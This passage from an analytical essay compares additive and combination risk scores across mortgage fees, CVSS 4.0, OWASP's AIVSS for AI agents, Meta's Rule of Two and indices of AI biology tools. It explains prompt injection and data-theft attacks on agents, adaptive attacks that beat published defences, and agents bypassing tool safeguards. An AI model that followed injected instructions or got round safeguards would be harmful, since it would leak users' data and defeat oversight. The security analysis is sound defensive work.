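| Credit score | Loan up to 30% of value | 60–70% | 80–85% | Over 95% |
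|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 or more | 0% | 0% | 0.375% | 0.125% |
| 700–719 | 0% | 0.375% | 1.5% | 0.875% |
| 639 or less | 0% | 1.5% | 2.875% | 1.75% |

A low credit score adds nothing to the fee when the loan is small compared with the home's value, but it adds 2.5 percentage points at a loan-to-value of 80 to 85 percent. Adding separate charges for the score and the deposit couldn't produce this pattern. But the fees don't depend only on the risk of default. They fall for the smallest deposits, probably because those borrowers also pay for mortgage insurance that covers some of the losses. Fannie Mae also waives the fees for many first-time buyers on modest incomes.

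Other features add further surcharges. A borrower with a credit score of 650 and a loan-to-value ratio of 78 percent starts at 2.25 percent of the loan amount. Buying a flat in a shared building adds 0.75 percent and a second mortgage adds 1.125 percent. The total is 4.125 percent, or $8,250 on a $200,000 loan. The added surcharges can vary with the loan-to-value ratio but not with the credit score, so someone with a score of 790 and the same loan-to-value ratio pays the same two surcharges.

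Fannie Mae makes one exception, for unusually large loans with adjustable interest rates. At a loan-to-value of 75 to 80 percent, an adjustable rate costs nothing extra on an ordinary loan, and a large loan with a fixed rate costs an extra 1 percent. But a large loan with an adjustable rate costs an extra 2.5 percent. The additional 1.5 percentage points are a charge for the combination, which has its own row in the list.

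The grid leaves out debt payments, even though they had a larger effect on defaults when deposits were small. Fannie Mae announced a surcharge for high debt payments in January 2023, then withdrew it in May before it took effect. A surcharge only makes a risky loan more expensive, and the Federal Reserve guidance warned that higher prices don't replace sound decisions about whom to lend to.

### Using decision trees to find combinations

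Someone has to know which combinations matter before giving each one a row in a grid. Dumitrescu, Hué and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning for Credit Scoring*, developed a way to find them automatically while keeping the form of a scorecard. Logistic regression is still the industry's standard method, largely because regulators expect lenders to use models that people can interpret, so the researchers wanted to keep it.

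*Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes a method that first builds very small decision trees. A tree with one split produces a rule about a single factor, such as "the loan is more than 90 percent of the home's value". A tree with two splits can produce a rule about a pair, such as "the credit score is below 660 and the loan is more than 90 percent of the home's value". Each rule becomes a new yes/no factor in a logistic regression, alongside the original factors. With 23 original factors there are 253 possible pairs, so the regression penalizes large weights to limit how far it fits patterns that arose by chance.

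A lender can read the result like an ordinary scorecard with some extra lines. If the rule about low scores and large loans has a weight, a borrower who meets both conditions loses more points. On four real credit datasets, Dumitrescu and colleagues found that their method predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression and about as well as a random forest, which averages many larger trees. As with the curves for pneumonia patients, some of the improvement may come from the rules about single factors.

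In 2026, Kanziga and colleagues tested a different mix, a logistic regression with a series of small decision trees trained to correct its errors. One test used records of 30,000 credit card holders in Taiwan to predict who would default the next month. Another used a survey of 23,524 people in Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda to predict who had a bank account, as a proxy for whether a lender could assess them at all.

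| Model | AUC, defaults in Taiwan | AUC, bank accounts in East Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.719 | 0.854 |
| Trees alone | 0.775 | 0.873 |
| Logistic regression corrected by trees | 0.776 | 0.869 |

The gain of 0.057 in Taiwan is far larger than the gain of less than 0.004 from pairs of factors in the pneumonia and readmission tests. Some of the Taiwan gain may come from limits of the logistic regression rather than from interactions. The regression divided numerical factors into bands that could represent a risk that rose unevenly, but not one that rose and then fell. It also left out factors that predicted little on their own. In East Africa, where the regression kept all ten factors, the gain was only 0.015.

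The East African test also shows that poorly scaled probabilities can easily be mistaken for a failure to capture combinations of factors. Kanziga and colleagues measured the average squared gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, where lower is better. The corrected model, which uses trees, reduced it from 0.158 to 0.085. Rescaling the logistic regression's probabilities, without any trees, reduced it to 0.088 and left the ranking of people unchanged. The original probabilities were poor mainly because the training had given extra weight to the rarer outcome.

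## Security scores for software flaws and AI agents

Attackers search for dangerous combinations of weaknesses in computer systems, whereas borrowers don't search for the combination that will cost a lender the most. If one system in a thousand has a dangerous pair of flaws, the pair may barely affect the average risk across all systems, but an attacker can scan the internet until they find that one. People who design security scores therefore can't dismiss a combination just because it is rare.

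The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the standard way to rate the severity of a software flaw. FIRST, a US non-profit that supports security teams, maintains it. CVSS gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The score depends mainly on how an attacker could get in and how much damage could follow.

### From a formula to 270 classes

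Even the older versions of CVSS did more than add up points. The version 3 formula multiplied four ratings for how easy a flaw was to exploit, combined the damage ratings separately, and added the two results. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaced the formula with a lookup table based on expert judgment.

The reasons in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) are mostly practical. FIRST wanted expert opinion to cover every possible flaw, but the factors allow about 15 million combinations, far too many for volunteers to rank. It therefore sorted the factors into groups with a few levels each:

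| Group of factors | Levels |
|---|---|
| How the attacker gets in | 3 |
| How difficult the attack is | 2 |
| Damage to the flawed system, and how much that damage matters to its owner | 5 |
| Damage to other systems | 3 |
| Whether attackers already use the flaw | 3 |

This gives 3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270 classes. Experts compared the classes in pairs, and FIRST turned their answers into a ranking with the Elo method, which chess organizations use to rank players from game results. Five committee members then marked the boundaries between low, medium, high and critical in the ranking, and FIRST averaged their choices. To score a flaw, the CVSS calculator looks up the score for its class and subtracts a small amount if some of the flaw's ratings are milder than the worst in that class.

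The levels depend on combinations. Under FIRST's formal specification, the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, a flaw reaches the top level for access only if an attacker can use it over a network, without an account and without any help from a user. A flaw that meets only one or two of these conditions reaches the middle level at best.

Another of FIRST's definitions has the same structure as the building manager's four rooms. A system's owner can rate how much secrecy and accuracy matter there. A flaw that leaks data is worst where secrecy matters most, and one that lets an attacker alter data is worst where accuracy matters most. FIRST gives both of these pairs the higher level. Swapping the pairings produces a leak where only accuracy matters and an alteration where only secrecy matters, and FIRST gives both the lower level. The four-factor proof shows that no sum can make this distinction,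 though a table easily can.

The old formula could also handle this case, because it multiplied each kind of damage by its importance to the owner. Its scores also agreed fairly well with the opinions of the experts who maintained it. *Measuring the CVSS Base Score Equation*, a study by the US standards institute NIST, compared version 3 scores with the closest scores that fully matched the experts' recorded opinions. The average gap was 0.13 points and the largest was 0.40, while the acceptable deviation was 0.20. So the table may not have made the typical score much more accurate, but it is easier to correct. If experts decide that one class's score is too low, they can raise it without changing the other 269, whereas a new weight in a formula would change scores everywhere.

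### Flaws used in sequence

CVSS rates one flaw at a time, but attackers often use several in a row. In its user guide, FIRST explains that an analyst can score such a chain by combining the easiest way in that any of the flaws offers with the worst damage that any of them allows. In FIRST's example, flaw A lets someone with an ordinary account on a computer take over the whole machine. Flaw B lets an outsider run programs as an ordinary user, if a real user unwittingly helps.

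| | What the attacker needs | Damage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw A | An account on the computer | High | 8.5 |
| Flaw B | A network connection and a user's unwitting help | Low | 5.3 |
| B, then A | A network connection and a user's unwitting help | High | 8.7 |

Flaw B supplies the access that flaw A requires. With flaw A alone, only people with accounts can take over the computer. The chain lets outsiders do it too if they can get a user to help, yet it scores only 0.2 points more than flaw A. A company that fixed critical flaws first would postpone all three, while one that started with high scores would fix A and so break the chain without noticing it.

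The difference can be much larger. In May 2025 the software company Ivanti disclosed two flaws in a product that organizations use to manage their staff's phones. The first, which Ivanti rated medium (5.3 on version 3 of CVSS), let outsiders past a login check. The second, which it rated high (7.2), let someone with high privileges run programs on the server. Together they let an outsider take over the server, and attackers had already used them against a small number of Ivanti's customers. Combining the first flaw's easier access with the second's worse damage gives a score of 9.8, which is critical.

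Chain scoring is guidance for analysts and not a formal part of CVSS, so it works only if somebody spots the chain. FIRST suggests that analysts list other flaws, or types of flaw, that attackers could combine with the one being rated. This helps when both flaws are in one product and the same company investigates them, but such combinations are harder to spot across products from different companies. An organization with 1,000 unfixed flaws has 499,500 pairs to consider, and although most of those pairs are harmless, nobody can check them all by hand.

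### OWASP's ten traits

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a language model, chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as email or a database. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, has extended CVSS to flaws in such agents with a score called AIVSS. Version 0.8 dates from March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). The security company Spektion reported that AIVSS was still at that version in mid-2026.

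OWASP argues that an agent's abilities make an ordinary flaw worse. Its example is a flaw that exposes a database, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor without asking anyone. The danger comes from the combination, since reading, interpreting and emailing each do much less harm alone.

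An assessor starts with the flaw's CVSS 4.0 score and rates ten traits of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Trait | What gets 1 point |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Acts in critical systems without human approval |
| Tools | Has broad, powerful tools |
| Language | Instructions in ordinary language directly control its actions |
| Context | Bases decisions on wide-ranging information about its surroundings |
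| Non-determinism | May respond very differently to the same input |
| Opacity | Nobody can trace why it acted |
| Persistence | Keeps memories from one session to the next |
| Identity | Can switch between roles and permissions |
| Multi-agent | Works in complex groups of agents |
| Self-modification | Can change its own tools or write and run code |

The assessor then adds the ten ratings and calculates

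uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor.

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if somebody has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 unless the organization can show that it has working safeguards.

The uplift adds part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. For a flaw with a CVSS score of 5.0, the gap is 5 points. With a threat multiplier of 0.97 and no safeguards, an agent with full ratings for autonomy, tools and language gets an uplift of 5 × 0.3 × 0.97, or about 1.5, so its AIVSS score is 6.5. Any of the 120 possible sets of three from the ten traits gives the same score. An agent with full ratings for five other traits, such as context, opacity, persistence, identity and multi-agent, gets 7.4.

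The difference matters because 6.5 is medium and 7.4 is high. OWASP tells users to ignore small differences within a band but act on differences between bands. A user who follows this advice will deal with the second agent first, even if a person must approve everything it does and its tools are read-only.

### A table that the equation leaves out

OWASP's equation gives all ten traits equal weight for every risk, although its document contains the information needed to improve on this. One table names the traits that matter most for each of ten risks. Tool misuse, for instance, depends most on autonomy, tools and language, while memory manipulation depends most on persistence, context and opacity.

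Suppose the assessor averaged only the three traits that the table names for tool misuse, and used that average in place of the sum divided by ten:

| Agent | AIVSS | Using only the three named traits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy, tools, language | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Context, opacity, persistence | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Context, opacity, persistence, identity, multi-agent | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| Autonomy and tools only | 6.0 | 8.2 |

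The right score for the agent in the last row, which has two of the three traits, depends on whether tool misuse requires all three. If it does, the score should stay at 5.0, and the assessor should multiply the ratings instead of averaging them. If each trait adds some risk alone, 8.2 may be reasonable. OWASP calls these the traits with the highest impact but doesn't claim that all of them are necessary.

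If the traits that the table names for each risk are necessary, no single set of weights can cover both tool misuse and memory manipulation. Tool misuse would require autonomy, tools and language, and memory manipulation would require persistence, context and opacity. Swapping language and opacity between two agents with these traits leaves one with autonomy, tools and opacity, and the other with persistence, context and language. Neither new set contains all the traits that the table names for any risk. The four-factor proof shows that any weights that flag both original agents must also flag at least one of the new ones. OWASP would therefore need a separate score for each risk. That would take little extra work, because an assessor who uses AIVSS already knows which flaw, and usually which risk, the score is for.

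In OWASP's worked examples, the assessors sometimes make this correction by judgment. For a poisoned software library, they score the language trait 0 because it plays no part in the attack, although the scoring rules are based on what the agent can do, not what the attack requires. Other examples include traits that the table doesn't list. In the one about missing activity logs, the table lists opacity, identity and non-determinism, but 4 of the 6.5 points come from other traits, such as autonomy and tools. Two careful assessors could easily make these choices differently.

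The cap at 10 limits how much the traits can matter for serious flaws. In OWASP's example of tool misuse, the CVSS score is 9.4, so the traits add only 0.5 points even though they total 9 out of 10. Seven of the worked examples end up rated critical, although only three were critical before the traits were added. Those ratings may describe such agents fairly, but they give a security team little help deciding which of the seven to fix first.

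### Does the CVSS score already include the combination?

A defender of AIVSS could reply that two agents like those in the table would rarely start with the same CVSS score. OWASP tells assessors to count damage to every system that a hijacked agent could reach through its tools or through other agents, so an agent with powerful tools would usually start higher. If the first agent's tools raised its CVSS score from 5.0 to 8.7, its AIVSS score would be 9.1, well above the second agent's 7.4.

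This reply works when the assessor traces what the agent could do and rates the damage accordingly. But the assessor has then found the combination before adding up any traits, so the sum contributes little. The sum may also count the same thing twice, because powerful tools raise the CVSS score and then add another point as a trait. A credit scorecard can do the same when it counts missed payments and maxed-out credit cards as separate evidence, though both reflect one problem.

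The reply is weaker when the assessor starts with an isolated flaw. An email reader, a file search and a web browser may each work as intended, so an assessor who checks them for faults one at a time may find nothing to score. The danger may come only from giving all three to the same agent.

OWASP is also working on decision trees based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The user of a decision tree answers one question at a time, and the answers lead to an action, such as fixing the flaw immediately or waiting for the next routine update. Like a lookup table, a tree can give any combination of answers its own outcome. OWASP plans to use the trees alongside AIVSS scores, but they were still a draft as of version 0.8.

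Ten traits with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but a decision tree needs to include only the questions that matter for the decision. If a danger requires three conditions, the tree can stop at the first "no", so it has only four endings. CERT/CC, a security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has rewritten the CVSS 4.0 classes as decision tables that give a severity band without a numerical score. However, a tree can't rank two flaws that reach the same ending.

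### The lethal trifecta

The programmer Simon Willison has described one such combination. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against giving one agent all three of these:

- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker could have written
- a way to send information out.

A language model receives everything, including its user's request and any web page or email it opens, as one sequence of text. It can't reliably distinguish its user's instructions from others in that sequence. An attacker can therefore hide instructions in an email, and an agent that summarizes the email may follow them. This is called prompt injection. If the agent can also read private files and contact the outside world, the attacker can have it collect the files and send them out.

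This kind of theft fails if any one condition is missing. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. Without outside text, the attacker can't give the agent instructions, and without a way to send data out, the agent can't pass it to the attacker. The agent may still make mistakes or mislead its user in these cases.

Willison lists more than a dozen products on which researchers had demonstrated attacks of this type, including products from Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Slack. The companies quickly fixed most of these flaws, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. But users can recreate the danger by connecting tools from different suppliers to the same agent, and then no supplier is responsible for the combination. Willison (2025) said in September 2025 that nobody had yet lost millions of dollars this way, so the evidence then came mainly from demonstrations.

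A single tool can also supply all three conditions. Willison describes a tool that connected agents to databases run by the company Supabase. It could read private tables and customers' support messages, and write replies visible to those customers. Supabase recommended a setting that lets the agent read but not write, which prevents it from leaking data through those replies.

A sum can represent the trifecta because it is a single pathway, but OWASP's ten traits don't match its three conditions. No trait directly measures whether strangers can put text in front of the agent. Access to private data and a way to send it out both fall largely under "tools", where an agent whose tools can only read gets 0. According to Willison, even loading an image from a website can send stolen data out, so an agent with all three conditions might get no points for its tools. New weights wouldn't fix this,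 because the score leaves out a necessary factor.

Ratings of 0.5 cause another problem. OWASP's scoring counts two half-present traits the same as one that is fully present, but a limited tool can do more than half the harm, because an attacker needs only one gap. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers, had restricted the outside addresses from which pages shown by its AI agent could load images, but the registration of one approved address had lapsed. Willison reports that researchers registered it and showed that they could collect customer data there. Salesforce then closed the gap. An assessor would probably have called the agent's ability to send data out "limited", although it was enough for the attack.

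For the same reason, Willison distrusts products that promise to filter out 95 percent of attacks. An attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version gets through. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) describes a test in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, many of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. A filter might justify a lower risk rating for ordinary errors, but the condition is still present when the attacker is determined.

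### The Rule of Two

Meta turned this idea into a rule for people who build agents. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lets an agent have at most two of three properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can reach sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things, such as files or accounts, or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. Meta adapted the rule from one that Google's Chromium browser project has used since 2019. Chromium's developers may not combine untrustworthy inputs, a programming language that allows certain memory errors, and high privileges.

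Meta gives an example of each permitted pair. A travel assistant can search the web and use a customer's private details (A and B) if the customer approves every booking. A research assistant can browse freely and fill in forms (A and C) if it runs in a closed environment without the user's accounts or data. A coding agent can change a company's live systems (B and C) if it reads only material from trusted authors.

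The rule is a points score with equal weights and a cut-off of 3. Unlike AIVSS, it has only three factors, all connected to one kind of attack, so unrelated traits can't push an agent over the cut-off. The rule also applies to one session at a time, so an agent can browse the web first and then give up outside communication before it opens private files.

Willison welcomed the rule because it covers more than data theft. Property C also includes the harm a hijacked agent might do by deleting files or changing settings without sending anything out. He later objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair "safe", because an agent that reads an attacker's instructions and can change things (A with C) may do damage even without access to private data. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

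Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, not only private data. An agent without B can change things and communicate, but only where it can't do serious harm to its user, as in a closed test environment. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

This answers the objection, but it makes the count harder to use. Almost any power to do serious damage now gives an agent both property B and property C. For example, an agent that can delete a company's public web pages has C, and it also has B because the website is an important system. A developer who reads B as only "private data" will count one property where Meta would count two.

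If B means only private data, as Willison first read it, an equal count can't express his exception. Every pair has a count of 2. A cut-off of 3 misses A with C, and a cut-off of 2 flags all the pairs. Unequal weights solve the problem. With 2 points each for A and C and 1 for B, the totals are:

| Properties | Equal count | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 3 |
| B and C | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 2 | 4 |
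| A, B and C | 3 | 5 |

A cut-off of 4 flags the combination of A and C but permits the other two pairs. A second cut-off at 5 can identify agents that also have access to private data. Willison's objection is therefore to the weights, and the developer can still add up points.

Weights still work if C is split into its two parts. Suppose data theft needs untrustworthy input, private data and outside communication, while sabotage needs only untrustworthy input and the power to change things. A score can give 3 points for untrustworthy input, 2 for the power to change things, and 1 each for private data and outside communication. With a cut-off of 5, it flags every agent that has all the factors for either danger, and no others. An agent with everything except untrustworthy input gets only 4. One score can cover both dangers because every prompt injection attack starts with untrustworthy input,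 whereas OWASP's ten risks have no trait in common.

Meta doesn't present the rule as a complete test of safety. It doesn't cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and a user may approve a harmful action without reading it. The rule also prevents agents from doing unsupervised work that many people want, such as using private records to answer email from strangers. A developer who finds the rule too strict may be tempted to mislabel a source as "trusted" or a system as "not sensitive", which would make the count unreliable.

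### Credit for safeguards

If a danger needs three conditions, removing one should remove the danger, but the AIVSS score drops only slightly. In the earlier example with a CVSS score of 5.0, removing one of the three full traits lowers the AIVSS score from 6.5 to 6.0. Yet OWASP recommends this kind of change when the uplift is large, telling organizations to restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy because fixing the underlying flaw may do little good.

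The mitigation factor has a much larger effect. It multiplies the whole score by 0.83 for partial safeguards and by 0.67 for strong ones, so an agent with strong safeguards cannot score above 6.7, which is medium, even if it has all ten traits and the worst possible flaw. OWASP requires strong safeguards to be effective, tested and consistently enforceable, and calls the 0.67 provisional. The reduction is reasonable for a safeguard that removes one of the necessary conditions, but an assessor who applied it to a filter that attackers can evade would hide a danger that remains.

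Canada's government uses a cruder discount in its Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire for federal departments that plan to automate decisions about the public. Answers add risk points, and the total as a percentage of the maximum determines which of four impact levels a project falls into. Projects earn separate points for safeguards, such as consulting experts and checking data for bias. A project that earns at least 80 percent of the available safeguard points gets 15 percent off its risk total, while one that earns 79 percent gets no reduction. A risk total of 55 percent of the maximum would fall to about 47 percent, which moves the project from level III to level II. At level III a person has to make the final decision, but at level II the system can decide alone. The discount is the same whether or not the safeguards address the project's most dangerous combination of risks.

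## Ratings of AI tools for biology, and general AI agents that can use them

Security scores usually rate flaws, but an AI tool for biology can be dangerous even when it works as intended. Scientists use these tools, which are trained on biological data, to predict how molecules behave or to design new molecules. The tools speed up work on drugs and vaccines, but some could also help a person develop a biological weapon. There are too many to study each one closely, so policymakers need a way to decide which to examine first.

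Many AI tools for biology take technical data instead of plain questions, so people need training to use them well. A general AI agent can now do part of the technical work for its user. A rating of the tool alone may therefore miss a danger that comes from using the tool and the agent together.

### The Global Risk Index

The research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools in September 2025. Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, outlines the method. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, shortlisted 367 that might be among the most advanced, and chose 57 to assess. They rated each of the 57 on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, then combined the ratings into a composite with three levels:

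| Level | Recommended response | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Act | 13 | 23% |
| Amber | Consider acting | 15 | 26% |
| Green | No immediate action | 29 | 51% |

The researchers picked the 57 to cover a range of tasks and types of tool at the frontier, so the percentages don't apply to all 1,131.

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts, 8 of the 13 highest-risk tools (61.5 percent) were fully open source. The other five were not, so a tool doesn't have to be fully open for the index to rate it red.

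The index also doesn't name the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, interpret this as a deliberate choice to avoid helping anyone who wants to misuse the tools. The precaution is sensible, but it removes one of the usual advantages of a score, which is that outsiders can look up a tool's ratings and dispute them.

### Does the rule for combining the ratings matter?

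Zakaria doesn't specify whether the composite adds the two ratings, multiplies them or looks them up in a table. The choice can change the order of the tools. Suppose an index rated both factors from 1 to 5:

| Invented tool | Capability | Availability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful but locked away | 5 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| Middling on both | 3 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Weak but free to everyone | 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

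Adding the ratings gives all three tools the same score, and multiplying them puts the middling tool first. Without changing the ratings, only a table could keep the middling tool first and also rank the powerful tool above the weak one, perhaps because the powerful tool, though locked away, might leak.

For deciding which tools are red, though, the points matter more than the rule. If there are only two ratings, and a rise in either never makes a tool safer, the designer can always choose points whose sum identifies the right tools. Suppose a powerful tool should be red at medium or high availability, a moderate one only at high availability, and a weak one never. The designer can give 1, 2 or 3 points for availability and 0, 1 or 2 for capability, with a cut-off of 4. This works for any such pattern because the designer can give each level of capability just enough points to reach the cut-off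 at the lowest availability that should count as red. Adding a second cut-off for amber can mean that no choice of points works, as happened with the hospital score NEWS2.

So a designer with only two ratings can probably combine them well enough. A harder problem is that two ratings of the tool may leave out something the danger depends on. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) bases its risk tiers on how capability, accessibility and possible consequences interact, and treats a capability's tier as dependent on context rather than fixed. On that view, the same tool could deserve one colour when a trained specialist uses it and another when a novice uses it with an AI agent.

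### Who supplies the skill

A scoring tool that RAND published in February 2026 rates the severity of a biological change on one axis and the skill an actor needs on the other.

As with any risk matrix, an assessor who rates changes one at a time could miss two that are mild alone but severe together. Two changes may also need different kinds of expertise, in which case a person with only one kind can't make both, even if each looks manageable to someone in the right field. An agent with both kinds would remove that obstacle.

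The skill a person needs also depends on the help available. The table shows two invented tools, with risk measured crudely as the harm from one misuse times the number of people able to use the tool:

| Tool | Harm from one misuse | People able to use it alone | People able to use it with an agent | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to use | 1 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 | 12,000 |
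| Hard to use | 5 | 500 | 8,000 | 2,500 | 40,000 |

Agents reverse the ranking of the two tools, making the second riskier than the first, although neither tool has changed. If agents multiplied the number of capable users by the same amount for every tool, they would raise the level of risk without changing the ranking. But agents can help most with tools that few people can use, so they could easily change the ranking too.

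Zakaria, one of the people behind the index, warns that the risk "fundamentally changes" when someone connects AI biology tools to general-purpose AI or builds them into agents, and that a tool isn't safe just because it is technically complex. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience expects people to send biology questions to agents that call on a suite of narrow tools, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* A report from Harvard's Belfer Center traces the risk to a combination of frontier AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, each useful on its own.

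For a while, assessors had little evidence on what agents could do with biological AI tools. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a July 2025 risk assessment from Shanghai AI Lab, did not evaluate language models combined with these tools because there were no standard benchmarks for doing so.

### RAND's test of seven models

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on seven frontier language models. Some models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, and the others were closed.

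The first part tested whether an agent could choose a suitable tool for a task. One set of questions described only the function needed, and another placed the task in a realistic research scenario. Each set came in multiple-choice and open-ended forms. Many models scored about 80 percent on the plain questions, but all seven did worse on the scenarios. Closed models often refused the scenario questions, or a filter blocked them. These refusals and blocks don't explain the whole drop, because models that answered nearly everything also did worse.

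In the second part, agents tried to run two of the tools on simplified tasks. They had to find their way around a tool's code, work out what information they needed and carry out basic operations. Agents could operate both tools, but most couldn't do so every time. Many failures came from mistakes in handling data or in working without supervision, and reliability varied from case to case.

Lee and colleagues also gave the agents prompts with increasing amounts of biological detail, to imitate users who knew more. The detail helped with some tasks but not others, and on one task many models did worse with more of it. They suspect that the extra information didn't address the mistakes the agents were making. An assessor who adds points for the user's knowledge to points for the agent's skill therefore can't assume that a higher total means a more capable combination of user and agent.

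Refusals raise a similar problem, because an agent's skill at running a tool helps a user only if the agent doesn't refuse to run it. The company that runs a closed model can make it refuse more or fewer requests, and a user may be able to remove an open model's refusals. A tool's effective risk could therefore change because of a decision by a company that has no connection to the tool.

This is good evidence that agents can supply some of the skill that an index might assume is scarce, but it doesn't measure how much they add to the danger. The tasks covered only the first stages of using a tool, with written prompts instead of real users, so the test can't show what an agent would let a novice do that they couldn't do alone. Lee and colleagues call for more targeted tests of agents' design abilities.

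### How an agent changes the other ratings

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief dated July 31, 2026, argues more broadly that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that are hard to see when assessors test either one alone. The brief comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, and draws on experts from inside and outside those companies.

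The Forum distinguishes between agents lowering barriers and raising the ceiling of harm. Agents may lower barriers by choosing tools, preparing data and explaining results for people who couldn't do so themselves. They may raise the ceiling by letting experts achieve things that were previously impractical. In a risk score, lower barriers reduce the skill needed to use a tool, and a higher ceiling means the tool's capability rating was too low. The Forum adds that agents may increasingly be able to reproduce some functions of tools that developers have restricted. If so, even a low availability rating may understate the risk.

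A single agent could therefore change every rating that an assessor had treated as a property of the tool. For this reason, the Forum asks developers to consider both how mature a tool is and how the AI system using it behaves, and calls for evaluations of the two together.

The Forum applies the same reasoning to safeguards. Citing experiments at RAND, it doubts that protections inside individual tools will be enough, because agents may ignore or bypass them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools that found safeguards of any kind in only 3 percent. Monitoring also has to cover combinations, since the signs of misuse may be spread over many actions by an agent rather than appear in one exchange with a user.

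The brief is preliminary, and the Forum doesn't estimate how much risk an agent adds to any given tool. The brief therefore supports testing agents and tools together more than it supports any particular way of scoring them.

### Scoring what the harm requires

An assessor can include agents by scoring each requirement for misuse, as with the fuels and sources of ignition earlier. Suppose misuse requires a capable tool, access to it and the skill to run it. A trained person or an agent can supply the skill, so the assessor rates skill by whichever is better, then acts on the lowest of the three ratings.

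A tool might score 5 out of 5 for capability and 4 for access, while the novice using it scores 1 for skill. If an agent raises the skill score to 4, the lowest rating rises from 1 to 4, while the sum rises only from 10 to 13. The lowest rating captures the change better, provided that all three requirements are necessary and that the user and the agent don't help each other. Lee and colleagues' results neither establish nor rule out the second condition.

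A simpler repair is to keep the sum and add an override rule. *OSINT BioGovernance Tool*, a hackathon project by Klycheva, James and colleagues, does this, though it scores biosecurity events, such as near misses, rather than tools. An analyst rates five factors from 1 to 5, adds them and converts the total to a scale from 0 to 100, where 60 or more is high. The capability factor, which draws on the Global Risk Index, measures how easy the hazard is to create or use, especially with help from AI. If capability is at least 4, and either the vulnerability of existing controls or the weakness of detection and response is also at least 4, the score can't fall below 60.

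These four invented events show what the override adds:

| Event | Hazard | Exposure | Capability | Vulnerability | Weak response | Score from sum | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 50 | 50 |

Events 1 and 2 are high, and events 3 and 4 are not. Yet for each factor, events 1 and 2 have the same pair of ratings between them as events 3 and 4. This is the same swap as in the four-room example, so no choice of points for the five factors could reproduce the rule with a single cut-off.

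The override covers only the pairs that its designers thought of, and they acknowledge that their team lacked deep experience in biosecurity. An event that scores 3 for capability and 5 for both vulnerability and weak response does not trigger it. If that event scores 1 on the other two factors, its overall score is only 50.

### Ranking tools for closer study

Zakaria presents the Global Risk Index as a way to choose tools for deeper assessment, and recommends urgent testing of the priority ones. A defender of the index can therefore reply that it was never meant to settle how dangerous a tool is. An index used like this can leave out agents and still be useful, as long as the later tests include them.

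Starting with ratings was also practical, because direct tests of biological tools are hard to design, as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had explained in 2024. A test for one kind of tool may make no sense for another, and each tool requires specific expertise to run. Ratings based on publications and expert judgment let researchers cover many tools at once. Agents may eventually make direct testing easier, because an agent that helps a novice run a tool can also help a tester run it.

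The reply works less well for tools that the index rates green. If an agent makes one of them much more dangerous, or combines several to do something none could do alone, a programme that studies only the red tools will miss it. Checking every tool and every combination would take a lot of work. The 57 tools form 1,596 pairs, and all 1,131 form 639,015.

Testing each tool with an agent is far more manageable. Seven models and 57 tools make 399 combinations, or 91 for the red tools alone. Lee and colleagues have tested 14 such combinations, using two tools and seven models. Testers could start with the red tools and add a random sample of green ones to see how often the index misses tools that become dangerous with an agent's help.

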